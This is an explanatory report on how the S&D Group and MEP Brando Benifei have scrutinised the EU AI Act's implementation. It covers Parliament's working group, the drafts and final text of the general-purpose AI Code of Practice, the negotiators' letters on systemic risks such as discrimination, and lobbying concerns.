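# The S&D Group's oversight of the EU AI Act's implementation and the AI Office

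## The AI Office, the Code of Practice and Parliament's working group

The Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats, or S&D Group, is the centre-left political group in the European Parliament. Since 2024 its members have followed how the European Commission applies the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Brando Benifei, an Italian S&D member of the European Parliament (MEP), does much of this work. He was one of the Act's two rapporteurs, the MEPs who led Parliament's work on the law, and since October 2024 he has co-chaired the working group in which Parliament monitors its implementation. The working group is cross-party, so when Benifei speaks as its co-chair he represents more than the S&D Group. When he signs a letter with other MEPs, he may be speaking for a different group of people.

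The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems with a particular use, and national authorities supervise most of those. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into many products. The Office organised the drafting of the code of practice for providers of these models, helped judge whether the code was good enough, and now enforces the law behind it. This gives one office a lot of discretion, which explains why the MEPs who negotiated the Act wanted to keep watching after the vote.

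### What providers of general-purpose models must do

The European Parliament and Council of the EU, in the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), created two tiers of duties for providers, meaning the companies that develop these models and put them on the European market. (The Council represents the governments of the member states.)

Article 53 requires every provider to keep up-to-date technical documentation of its model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers must also give information to the companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

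The second tier covers models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, such as those to public health, public security or fundamental rights. Under Article 55, providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

Whether a model belongs in this tier depends on its capabilities, which are hard to measure directly, so Article 51 uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) is legally presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold.

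A company that keeps a model inside its own products still has to meet the Act's obligations for providers. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider also places a model on the market when it integrates the model into its own AI system and offers that system. There is an exception for models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but it does not cover models with systemic risk.

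All these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. From that date it can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and, under Article 101, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office could not punish breaches and depended on companies' cooperation, mainly through the Code of Practice.

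### How a voluntary code acquires legal weight

Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not specify which risks to look at, what counts as an adequate assessment, or whether anyone outside the company has to check it. The Code of Practice, provided for in Article 56, supplies that detail.

No EU institution votes on the Code's text as Parliament and the Council vote on a law. The AI Office convened the drafting process. The European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* described a series of drafts with input from model providers, the companies that build on their models, civil society, rightsholders and academics. Participants met in a plenary and four working groups, which were separate from Parliament's working group. Independent experts chaired these meetings and wrote the drafts. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, according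 to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last concerns only models with systemic risk.

The Code was published on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the 2 May deadline set by Article 56. The article also allowed the Commission to impose common rules of its own if no code was finished by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* dates the Code's endorsement by the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to 1 August, one day before the duties for general-purpose AI models began and the Commission's power to impose rules became available.

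The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) told prospective participants that providers could rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance or use "alternative adequate means". Unlike a harmonised standard, which is a technical norm from the European standards bodies, the Code does not give companies a presumption of conformity. Under that presumption, a company following the standard counts as compliant until someone shows otherwise.

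The original Article 56(6) of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity within the Union. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU removed that option through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, reasoning that codes have "limited legal effect" and so do not need formal approval. Under the new wording, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

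The Code matters more in practice than its legal status suggests, because there are no standards for general-purpose models to use instead. The European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not even requested such standards by then, and that it presented the Code as a practical tool comparable to them. A provider that does not sign the Code has to build its own case for compliance and put it to the AI Office, which has already declared the Code adequate. Whoever influenced the drafts therefore influenced what the law would mean for some years, which is why MEPs fought over a document they had no vote on.

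### What Parliament can do after the vote

Parliament has no role in Article 56. Its power over the rest of the system depends on the type of legal act, as the table shows.

| Instrument | Who decides | Parliament's formal power |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Independent chairs draft it; the Commission assesses it | None |
| Implementing acts, such as the fallback common rules | The Commission, with a committee of member states | No veto |
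| Delegated acts, such as changes to the 10^25 threshold | The Commission | Veto, and power to revoke the delegation |
| Amendments to the AI Act | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Full vote |
| Annual EU budget | Parliament and the Council | Full vote |

The veto over delegated acts is the strongest of the powers specific to implementation. Delegated acts let the Commission change or supplement non-essential parts of a law. For general-purpose models, the Commission can use them to change the compute threshold, revise the criteria for designating models with systemic risk and, under Article 53, amend the annexes that list what providers must document. Under the procedure, as the European Parliament and Council of the EU restated it in 2026, a delegated act takes effect only if neither institution objects within three months. Either can extend this period by three months,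 and either can revoke the Commission's delegated power altogether. The delegation for general-purpose models runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament can object to a delegated act only by a majority of all its members, not just of those voting. It can accept or reject the act but not amend it. If MEPs think a new threshold is too high, they can block it and keep the old one, but they cannot set a different one.

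Parliament has more influence through the budget and legislation, but both work more slowly. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office is to receive "adequate resources", but without prejudice to the budgetary procedure, so Parliament and the Council still negotiate the amount each year. Parliament can also take part in amending the Act itself, as it did when it adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026. The text of that vote, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), responds to a Commission proposal, since Parliament cannot table a bill of its own.

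MEPs can still question the Commission. Article 230 of the same treaty obliges it to reply, though not to give a useful answer, and Parliament's Rules of Procedure give it three weeks for a priority written question and six for any other. Committees can hold hearings and invite Commission officials, companies and experts, but they cannot force a company to attend. None of this obliges the Commission to change a draft. It does put the Commission's reasons on the record, and it can be awkward for the Commission to ignore MEPs who will later vote on the budget and on amendments.

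### The letter of July 2024

Benifei and other MEPs first used the informal route before the newly elected Parliament had sat. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) reported on 11 July 2024 that they had written a letter objecting to the Commission's plan for the Code, which they understood was to work at first only with the providers of general-purpose models. They wrote that this risked letting the companies "define concrete practices on their own terms". They asked for an inclusive process involving civil society, academics and other businesses, and argued that a code written by dominant firms would carry less authority abroad. The Italian news agency described the signatories as a group of MEPs and named only Benifei. The S&D Group as such did not send the letter.

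*EU's AI Office to make open call for help* (Bertuzzi, 2024), also published on 11 July, reported that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, had quickly replied that participation would be by open call. Within weeks, the European Commission published the call, *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which invited civil society organisations, rightsholders, academics and independent experts to apply alongside industry by 25 August. The AI Office ran a public consultation at the same time. ANSA (2024) called this a turning point and mentioned it alongside the MEPs' letter.

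The letter may have caused the change, since the sequence fits and the MEPs got almost exactly what they had asked for. But Bertuzzi also reported that the call might go out as early as the following week, and an office seldom prepares a call in a few days. The Commission may already have been moving in that direction, and the letter either settled the matter or only got Breton to commit himself in public. In either case, the change concerned who could take part and left open how much weight the AI Office and the chairs would give each participant.

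### The working group

Over the same summer, the two committees that had jointly led Parliament's work on the Act, IMCO (internal market and consumer protection) and LIBE (civil liberties), agreed to make the scrutiny permanent. CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation* reports that they were concerned about the transparency of the AI Office's staffing and the place of civil society in implementation. Parliament already had similar working groups for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's laws on online platforms. MLex, a regulatory news service quoted in CAIDP's *European Parliament Sets Up Working Group*, described their purpose as monitoring enforcement and keeping up pressure on the Commission.

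Setting up the working group took until October, largely because some of its expected members had lost their seats or left Parliament at the June elections. *European Parliament working group on AI moves ahead amid political games* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported in mid-September that one committee had approved the group's composition and working method while the other was still looking for replacements. LIBE's coordinators, the MEPs who speak for each political group in a committee, gave their approval on 14 October. *European Parliament's civil liberty committee clears AI working group* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the favourite to co-chair the group with Benifei was then Sophie Wilmès, a former Belgian prime minister. Two days later the post went to Michael McNamara, a first-term Irish MEP. *Michael McNamara appointed co-chair of European Parliament's AI working group* (Bertuzzi, 2024) traced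 the decision to an internal meeting of Renew Europe, the liberal group.

McNamara represents LIBE and Benifei represents IMCO. This is the same split between committees and political groups as in the negotiations on the Act, when Benifei's co-rapporteur was Dragoș Tudorache of Renew. Kroet noted in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers* that McNamara had entered Parliament only in July 2024. Benifei is the only co-chair who negotiated the Act, which probably explains some of his prominence in the years since, although he is only a substitute member of IMCO.

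Other committees wanted seats on the working group, including JURI (legal affairs), which has an obvious interest in copyright, as Kroet reported in *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group*. By 2026 the group included members from JURI, ITRE (industry, research and energy) and CULT (culture and education), according to Keuten (2026) in *Échange interparlementaire*, a report to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives on a meeting between the group and national parliamentarians. Birgit Sippel of Germany, also from the S&D Group, joined Benifei at the start. Members from outside the S&D Group include Markéta Gregorová of the Czech Pirate Party and Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens.

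The group has no formal powers, so it cannot table amendments or make binding requests. It holds meetings, mostly closed, and a co-chair then reports on them publicly to a committee. In April 2026, McNamara told national parliamentarians that the group talks to the AI Office, the drafters of the Code, data protection authorities, standards bodies, civil society, industry and consumer representatives. He and Benifei have also extended the scrutiny to the member states through two exchanges with national parliaments, the first in December 2025 and the second in April 2026. At the second, Benifei pointed out that, seven months after the legal deadline, only eight countries had named the authority that was to act as their central contact point, and he asked the visitors how closely their parliaments were watching.

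Javier Zarzalejos, who chairs LIBE, told the same meeting that the working group convenes every month. The public record is less complete and depends on what the co-chairs choose to report. The European Parliament's page on the group lists five dated reports to committee from January to May 2025, one more on the meetings of 30 April and 17 June, and then only entries for September and December 2025 and February 2026.

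The method worked well in the first months. On 24 October 2024 the group met in Strasbourg, with the AI Office attending for the first time. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act's early days* that members asked for the list of participants in the Code and for a chance to give the Code's chairs their views once a first draft existed. MEPs needed the list to check whether the open call had produced the mix of participants that the July letter had demanded, and without contact with the chairs they could comment on the text only from outside. Benifei told Bertuzzi that missteps this early might be "disastrous".

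McNamara reported on the meeting to LIBE on 21 November and took questions from its members, according to Regulamento IA's *Working Group*, a copy of Parliament's page. The first draft of the Code was out by then. The group met again on 4 December and planned another session for the 11th. The European Parliament's *Draft Agenda* (2024) for IMCO listed Benifei's report as the first item after the formalities on the morning of 5 December. Stieffatre's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice* says that Benifei called for clearer and stronger measures on the working group's behalf, and that the second draft was expected the following week.

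## Objections to the drafts of the Code, December 2024 to March 2025

The independent experts who chaired the drafting published drafts of the Code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text. Benifei passed the working group's comments on the first two drafts to IMCO. After the third, he and seven other people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission. They objected that companies with the most capable models would no longer have to check those models for various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, such as large-scale discrimination.

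### The working group on the first two drafts

Benifei reported to IMCO as co-chair on 12 December 2024. According to Stieffatre, he called for mandatory sharing of information that could be used to check models for bias and compliance with EU data protection law. The group also wanted a clearer method for deciding what counts as a systemic risk, and asked for the second draft to require providers to have an independent expert assess these risks and the measures against them.

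The drafters had not settled the method for selecting risks either. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs and vice-chairs (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) asked readers how it should be done. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of 19 December set out several considerations, the first of which was that a risk should be specific to "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Discrimination stayed on the main list in that draft, so the criterion made little difference at first. In March the chairs used it to justify a shorter list. The working group got its clarification, but Benifei disliked the result.

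The AI Office had different doubts, which it set out in a note in the second draft. It argued that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code, so the criteria and the list might belong in its own guidelines. That would have moved the decision from the independent chairs to the Commission.

The group made some progress on independent assessment, then lost part of it. The first draft already included a measure on this. The second required companies to include any reports by outside assessors in the model report, the document in which they explain a model's risks to the AI Office. According to the LexisNexis note *EU AI Act*, the third draft narrowed third-party evaluations and allowed a grace period until November 2025.

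Benifei returned to IMCO on 17 February 2025 to report on the second draft. He still had "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data and about how much companies that build on a model could learn about it, as Agence Europe reported in *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. The Code could address only part of this complaint, because it covers the documentation that providers give to other companies, while the public summary of training content depends on a separate template that the AI Office was preparing.

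### What the third draft changed

The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) presented it as more streamlined, with two commitments for all providers and sixteen more for those whose models carry systemic risk. The chairs had removed the performance indicators because they thought companies could game many of them. One such indicator was the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level.

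The chairs had also cut back public reporting. The second draft required companies to publish redacted versions of their safety frameworks and model reports. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required this only where necessary to assess and mitigate risks. The chairs explained that this followed the Act more closely, though they acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common in the industry.

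The MEPs objected most to the new list of risks. Large-scale discrimination shows what changed.

| Draft | Place of discrimination | What a company that signed had to do |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | One of six listed systemic risks | Treat it as a systemic risk |
| Second, 19 December 2024 | One of five "selected" systemic risks | Treat it as a systemic risk |
| Third, 11 March 2025 | An example in a list of risks "for potential consideration" | Select it only if it is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |

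In the second draft, the chairs gave concrete examples of discrimination risks. Models used in high-stakes automated decisions could lead to illegal discrimination against large numbers of people, and discriminatory patterns could pass from one model into many products. In March the chairs kept four risks on the main list: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over autonomous models. They moved non-discrimination to the lower list, along with privacy, child sexual abuse material and risks to democratic processes.

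Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise 'great concern'*, reported that the letter's signatories objected to the hierarchy of risks introduced in the third draft. But the two lists date from December, when privacy and child sexual abuse material were already on the lower one. The third draft, in March, added discrimination to the lower list.

Companies had to define tiers of severity for the four risks on the main list and try to measure their progress towards those tiers with quantitative indicators. The tiers were optional for other risks.

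The chairs said they had shortened the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and because they thought that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, dealt better with some of the rest. They stressed that they considered those risks serious.

The letter overstates how optional it was to assess the risks on the lower list when it calls this "entirely voluntary". Under the draft's measure on selecting risks, companies "shall additionally select" any other systemic risk that is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. They also had to document their selection in the model report, where the AI Office could question it. However, the chairs' own summary of changes described the additional risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". A regulator could therefore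 have used the measure to challenge a company that cited the summary as grounds for skipping discrimination.

The change in how the draft covered democracy was smaller than the letter suggests, because manipulation stayed on the main list. The chairs had dropped the references to elections and democratic values, but their description of manipulation could still have covered a large campaign to distort how people vote.

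### Who signed the letter

The letter went to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, on 25 March 2025. Meyer (2025) published it in full in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. Most of the signatories had been shadow rapporteurs, the MEPs who follow a law for their political groups.

| Affiliation | Signatory | Role in the negotiations |
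|---|---|---|
| S&D | Brando Benifei | Rapporteur |
| S&D | Petar Vitanov, former MEP | Shadow rapporteur, LIBE |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | Axel Voss | Shadow rapporteur, LIBE; rapporteur, JURI |
| European People's Party | Deirdre Clune, former MEP | Shadow rapporteur, IMCO |
| Renew Europe | Svenja Hahn | Shadow rapporteur, IMCO |
| Greens/EFA | Kim van Sparrentak | Shadow rapporteur, IMCO |
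| Greens/EFA | Sergey Lagodinsky | Shadow rapporteur, LIBE |
| Council of the EU | Carme Artigas, former Spanish minister | Negotiator for the Spanish presidency |

Press accounts were imprecise about who sent the letter. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) attributed it to MEPs, but only five of the eight signatories held seats at the time, and Artigas had negotiated for the Council. De La Feld (2025), in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, wrote that Parliament's four majority groups had expressed concern. The signatories wrote as the Act's negotiators, and neither the S&D Group nor the working group sent the letter. Neither Michael McNamara, the working group's other co-chair, nor Dragoș Tudorache, Benifei's co-rapporteur on the Act, signed it.

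### The legal argument

The signatories cite the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which mentions effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They also cite recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, which names discrimination, disinformation and harm to democratic processes. They conclude from both that it is "crystal clear" that risks to fundamental rights are systemic risks.

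The signatories then distinguish which models belong in the top tier from what their providers must assess, two questions they think the drafters had confused. Under Article 51, a model belongs in the tier because of its capabilities, for which the 10^25 threshold is a stand-in, or because of its size, impact and reach. Once a model is in the tier, they argue, its provider must assess every systemic risk it may pose, and its capabilities no longer matter. They compare this with the Digital Services Act, under which very large platforms must assess a set of systemic risks once the Commission has designated them.

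They conclude from this that the draft narrows the law, which they argue a code cannot do. They cite judgments of the EU's Court of Justice that bar the legislature from delegating the essential rules on a subject. Finally, they ask Virkkunen to ensure that the Code reflects the Act and, if necessary, to reject any version that does not.

### Testing the argument against Article 3(65)

The best reply to the letter is that its quotations leave out a condition. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to the interests that the letter lists. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products built on it. The signatories quote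 the interests but omit the opening condition about high-impact capabilities. They also quote a sentence from recital 111 without its opening words, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* gives as "Since systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities".

This weakens the second step of the signatories' argument. They are right that choosing the models and listing their risks are separate tasks. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with "systemic risks", and Article 3(65) attaches the capability condition to the risk itself, so a model's place in the top tier does not turn every harm it might do to fundamental rights into a systemic risk. The comparison with the Digital Services Act gives the argument little support, since the AI Act has its own definition of systemic risk.

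How much the condition excludes depends on what "specific to" means. On a strict reading, a risk qualifies only if less capable models do not pose it. Help with building a biological weapon might qualify, but biased output would not, because weaker models produce that too. The European branch of the Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, warned in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft would leave out risks to rights that are unrelated to what distinguishes the most advanced models. On a looser reading, a risk also qualifies if high capabilities make it much larger, for example because banks and employers trust a very capable model with decisions about millions of people.

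Recital 110 of the AI Act favours the looser reading because it lists the ways in which models can cause "harmful bias and discrimination" alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A recital cannot override an article, but it would be odd to read the article so that the legislature's own examples never qualify. The European Commission's question-and-answer document on these models also gives "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of systemic risk. The strict reading is also awkward because a model can enter the top tier through its reach alone under recital 111, and its provider might then have no systemic risks to assess.

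The Act does not make all risks to fundamental rights systemic, and "crystal clear" is too strong. The signatories had a better argument in recital 110, which makes it hard to defend a main list that omits discrimination, but the letter cites that recital only in its footnotes.

The signatories also wrote that this "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the deal struck in closed talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Parliament's negotiators from four political groups and the Council's negotiator agreed on this point, which is good evidence of what they intended but does not settle what the agreed text says. Outsiders have no public record of the talks against which to check the negotiators' account.

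The signatories are right that a code cannot narrow a law, but this proves less than they wanted. The judgments they cite concern powers that a legislature delegates to another body, whereas the Code is voluntary. Recital 116 of the Act also provides that codes should help to establish a taxonomy of systemic risks. In the third draft's preamble, the chairs had written that gaps in the Code do not absolve providers of their duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If discrimination is a systemic risk under the Act, it remains one whether or not the Code lists it. The practical danger was that a company could follow the Code, ignore discrimination and point out that the AI Office had found the Code adequate.

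The Commission could have imposed common rules of its own, which the letter asked for as a last resort. But the MEPs would have gained little from that, since Parliament has no veto over such rules either.

### Support from civil society

Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and CDT's European branch, backed the negotiators in a letter to Virkkunen, *Civil society's urgent warning*. They warned that if a provider did not select a risk, outside assessors would not examine it, and the provider could refuse to share information about it with the companies building on its model. This would have weakened two of the requests Benifei had brought to IMCO in December, on independent assessment and on information about bias.

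The organisations also answered two arguments for the draft that the MEPs had not addressed. The first was that the Code should stay close to AI companies' existing safety frameworks to make compliance easy. They replied that all but one of the frameworks the chairs had cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. The second argument was that discrimination arises mainly in finished products, so the companies that make those products should deal with it. The organisations replied that the Act requires model providers to assess systemic risks whatever duties others have, and that the way a company trains and fine-tunes a model affects these risks. This reply is convincing for bias that a model carries into many products, but weaker where the harm depends on how one employer uses one tool.

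Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models for other developers, also objected to the four selected risks, and wrote in *EU AI Act: Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* that it had done so since the first draft. It welcomed regular updates to the Code because they would let companies focus on more immediate risks instead of predicting the technology years ahead.

### The replies, and pressure from the United States

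A Commission spokesperson told Meyer the Commission would answer the letter in due course and "reserves its position at this stage pending the final draft". Marietje Schaake, a former MEP who chaired the drafting group on governance, remarked on the letter's strong wording about the law's scope and noted its suggestions for the text. She said the drafters looked forward to discussing the final version with all stakeholders, but neither she nor the spokesperson defended the new list or promised to change it.

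Benifei's comments were more hopeful than the letter. He and other former negotiators met the AI Office's experts on the day they sent it, and the next day he told Meyer that "there is space for improvement". The meeting may have had as much influence as the letter, since it let the MEPs argue over particular passages.

Speaking for himself, Benifei also suggested that the changes were a response to pressure from the United States, where the Trump administration opposed European technology rules. Benifei, who chairs Parliament's delegation for relations with the US, called it "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the administration. The timing fits, because Trump took office between the second and third drafts. But Benifei offered no evidence that American officials had influenced the list of risks, and the chairs gave legal reasons for the changes.

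In an interview with the Italian agency Askanews, which De La Feld summarised, Benifei also criticised the third draft's rules on copyright compliance and its provisions on sharing technical and security information. European rightsholders' associations said jointly that they could not support a code that contravened EU law and ignored the legislators' intentions. Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, left the drafting process on 2 April. It complained of industry's influence and said that the Code had no concrete provision to protect access to reliable information.

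### The evidence on lobbying

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the drafting using interviews and lobbying papers. Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported their findings shortly before the Code's original deadline of 2 May 2025. The chairs had invited model providers to dedicated workshops, which fifteen US companies attended, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Civil society groups, publishers and smaller companies were mostly limited to voting on questions and comments in an online tool during larger meetings. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* likewise argued that a few American companies had privileged access. Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Coded for Privileged Access*, also accused large technology companies of fighting hard against attempts to regulate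 the development of the most advanced models.

The Commission confirmed that the US Mission to the EU had sent it a letter against the Code, but denied any "structural favouring". Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of the third draft, which offered dedicated workshops to model providers and member states. The chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models, but only for the last round. MEPs also had their own channel, since the chairs listed meetings with representatives of Parliament as part of the process.

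Unequal access is well established, but its effect on the list of risks is unclear, because the chairs had also held workshops with providers before the second draft, and that draft left discrimination where it was. The chairs attributed many of the March changes to stakeholder feedback but did not name the stakeholders, so outsiders cannot tell which companies, if any, asked them to move discrimination.

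In June 2025 the two groups went to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that in their complaint the groups alleged conflicts of interest at the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting.

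## The final Code: late changes, written questions and qualified support

On 9 July 2025 the working group's co-chairs, Benifei and McNamara, joined other MEPs in accusing the Commission of allowing late cuts to the Code. A week later they urged every provider to sign it. The Commission had published the final text between the two statements, and it addressed part of the complaint that Benifei and the other negotiators had made in March. Companies now have to consider risks to fundamental rights and democracy, but they can still conclude that a risk such as discrimination is not systemic and do nothing more about it.

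### The written questions of 9 July

The Commission presented the last changes to participants in an online meeting on 3 July. The next day, an open letter, the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025), objected to one change, the deletion of the provisions on public transparency. These provisions concerned a company's safety framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risks, and its model report on each model. The presenters had indicated that the Act gave no legal basis for making companies publish these documents.

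The signatories, who included the AI safety organisations SaferAI and The Future Society, replied that under Article 56, codes should cover the documentation of systemic risks. They added that publication would take companies little extra effort, since they have to write the documents for the AI Office anyway. The point about effort is good, but the legal point is weaker, because documenting a risk is not the same as publishing the document. The signatories asked for the wording of the second or third draft to be restored.

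MEPs raised the same issue on 9 July in written questions to the Commission. Andrews names five of them in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*: Benifei, McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak. They came from four political groups, so this was again a cross-party initiative rather than an S&D Group one. Unlike in March, both co-chairs were among the critics.

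The MEPs objected to the "last-minute removal of key areas" such as public transparency, and to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risks, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*. Voss wrote on LinkedIn that the group still thought the Code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty.

The MEPs also asked how the Commission could consider due process safeguarded when it had not consulted Parliament on such significant changes, while most providers had "reportedly received the full text". The Commission had no legal duty to consult Parliament on the Code, but the complaint is fairer as a political one because the Commission had insisted that all participants had the same channels. As the word "reportedly" indicates, the MEPs were relying on other people's accounts of who had seen the draft.

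No answer from the Commission has come to light. An answer could hardly have changed the text, because the Commission published the Code the next day. The Commission would have had until about 30 July, two days before it endorsed the Code, to answer a priority question, and until about 20 August to answer an ordinary one.

### Which risks a company must assess

When the Code appeared on 10 July, Benifei told Andrews that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Providers had also won "important concessions", he said, so they had "no excuse not to uphold the Code". ANSA (2025) reported that he admitted the text was "not perfect" because of pressure from large developers. He wanted strict checks, and sanctions for companies that did not comply. No separate statement by the S&D Group has come to light.

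The safety and security chapter supports much of what he said about both sides' gains. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) keeps the third draft's main list of four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation). Every signatory with a top-tier model must treat these as systemic.

For all other risks, the company follows a process with three steps:

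1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic. The list must cover five types of risk, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. The company "will draw upon" a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. The chapter names "discriminatory bias" as one possible source.
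3. It decides which of the risks are systemic, using the three conditions in Article 3(65), including the disputed one about high-impact capabilities.

The table compares what this means for the four listed risks and for discrimination.

| Stage | The four listed risks | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the risk | Required | Required |
| Treat it as systemic | Always | Only if the company finds that it meets the three conditions |
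| Define an acceptable level | Measurable tiers | If systemic: measurable tiers, or other criteria where tiers do not suit |
| Release the model | Only if the company judges the risk acceptable | If systemic: the same |

Suppose thousands of employers use one model to rank job applicants. Under the final Code, the model's provider has to consider discrimination. The provider can still argue that weaker models are biased too, so the risk is not specific to high capabilities, and assess it no further. If it instead accepts that employers trust the model because it is so capable, it has to test the model for bias, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and withhold the model if the risk is unacceptable.

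Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, described this as an attempt to "split the difference". That roughly describes the procedure, but the March signatories lost on the legal question because the chairs made the link to high-impact capabilities an essential condition for each risk.

The chapter gives some support to a looser reading of that condition. If a risk "increases with model capabilities", the chapter counts that towards calling it systemic, but only as a contributing factor. The chairs preferred a strict reading. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". If the AI Office takes that advice, companies will seldom have to treat discrimination as systemic.

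The AI Office can check how a company looked for risks, because the company must describe its search for all five types in the model report and keep a record of its key decisions in case the Office asks for it. The chapter does not expressly require a reason for each risk the company rejects. Such a requirement would have made weak reasoning easier to spot.

Companies must also report some harms that they never classed as systemic risks. If a model's involvement in a serious incident leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, the company must report it to the AI Office within 15 days of learning of the model's role. This covers some discrimination that the company's own assessment might leave out, but only after it has happened.

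The final Code addresses risks to democracy better than it addresses discrimination. Its description of manipulation, which applies to every signatory in the top tier, again mentions democracy after the March cuts, stating that such capabilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights".

The working group also got most of what it had requested in December 2024 on independent assessment. Outside evaluators must examine a model before release except in narrow circumstances, and a company that does not use them must justify this in its model report. After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gasiola, 2025) calls outside evaluation a controversial provision. But the evaluators test for the systemic risks that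 the company has identified, so a company that rules out discrimination at the third step also avoids an outside test for it, as civil society groups had warned in the spring.

### What companies must publish

The final Code contains a measure on public transparency, contrary to what the MEPs had written the day before. Companies must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a model report must describe, in general terms, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Companies may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. They need not publish a report on a model that is no riskier than a suitable earlier one.

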